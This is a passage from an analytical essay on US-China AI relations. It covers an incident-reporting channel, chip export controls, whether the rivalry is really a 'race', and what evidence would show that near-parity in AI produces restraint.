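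The new AI channel resembles the hotline more than the naval agreement. A captain in 1972 knew what a collision was, but Berkowitz writes that it is not clear which AI incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would tell the other. According to EconoTimes, the governments have not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. A government also cannot report an accident that a private AI company has kept from it.

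Even when a communication channel works, one side may refuse to use it. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, and China refused.

A message also helps only if the receiver has reason to believe it. Suppose an AI agent from one country damages a power company in the other, and the victim thinks an accident and an attack are equally likely. If the first government would report 90 per cent of real accidents and falsely claim an accident after 30 per cent of attacks, its message raises the chance that this was an accident to 75 per cent. If it would send the same message either way, the chance stays at 50 per cent. A warning that arrives before the victim has noticed anything is more convincing, because an attacker who sent one would lose the advantage of surprise. The channel would therefore be most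 useful if governments reported incidents early, but they would then have to admit failures that the rival might never have discovered.

### Signs of continued racing

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies can rent. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) saw the new restrictions as one test of the improvement in relations. Bessent said that the agreement on human involvement would survive the competition, but that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

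Export controls restrict what China can build, and China has not agreed to them. They are meant to preserve an inequality and, unlike the naval treaty of 1922, do not limit the country that imposes them. They may give the United States more time, but they also encourage China to make its own chips, which American officials could not withhold in a later dispute. Bessent said that China had ordered few H200s while it tried to build up its own industry.

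The leaders' statements also suggest a race. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's latest five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology, according to Lonergan. These statements are partly meant for audiences at home. The chip restrictions are better evidence of a race because they cost American companies sales.

### Is "race" the right word?

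The United States and China may not be racing toward the same goal. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?*, a 2026 podcast episode, discusses how their AI strategies differ. The leading American companies have spent enormous sums on building the most capable models. China's government has put more emphasis on spreading AI through industry and public services, and a plan it published in 2025 set targets for how widely people and businesses should use AI. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that China is also courting other countries with open-source AI.

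American companies also compete with one another, so OpenAI and Anthropic would still have strong reasons to build better models if every Chinese laboratory closed. Colin Gray raised a similar objection to the term "arms race". If his objection applies to AI, a slowdown in one country might not produce a slowdown in the other.

The objection applies better to companies than to governments. Commercial rivalry between American firms does not explain why Washington restricts Chinese access to chips, or why Beijing wants to replace those chips with domestic ones. "Race" is therefore a fairly accurate description of chip policy, but a poor one of much of the spending on models. Calling the rivalry a race can also help make it one, because a government that believes it is in a race has less reason to accept limits.

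Different goals would also make parity harder to judge. If China caught up in AI models while the United States fell behind in using AI in factories, each government could conclude that it was losing.

### What would show that parity caused restraint?

The United States and China have not attacked each other, but this is little evidence that near-equality in AI restrains them. Nuclear weapons and trade gave them strong reasons to avoid war long before their AI models were close in capability.

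The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons is also weak evidence that near-equality has restrained either country. The United States had made a similar commitment with Britain and France in 2022, without waiting for China to match it, which suggests American officials thought human control was sensible whatever their rivals did. China's motives may also be partly domestic. Lonergan notes that China sees AI as a risk to the regime and the Communist Party as well as to international security. A party worried about its own control would have reason to restrict AI even if American laboratories were years behind.

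Parity may partly explain the dialogue, though talking is not itself restraint. Bessent justified the dialogue by saying that greater openness between "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world" was very important, and the United States would have had less reason to set up such a channel with a country far behind. But the talks also grew out of trade negotiations in which both sides wanted other things, including lower tariffs.

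Better evidence would begin with a government giving up something it wanted to do and could do, such as a larger training run or a new autonomous weapon, on condition that its rival did the same. The government would also have to resume if the rival cheated. Records of private discussions could show whether leaders held back because they feared the rival's response, as Ambros's testimony did for Hitler and nerve gas, or because they feared an accident, wanted to save money or needed a trade deal.

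Another test is how the leading country responds as the gap changes. If parity causes restraint, that country should become more willing to accept limits as its rival catches up, and less willing as its lead grows. A single agreement cannot show this, because trade relations, the perceived danger of AI and the gap in models may all change in the same year. The American position fits the second half of the prediction. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the US lead, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).
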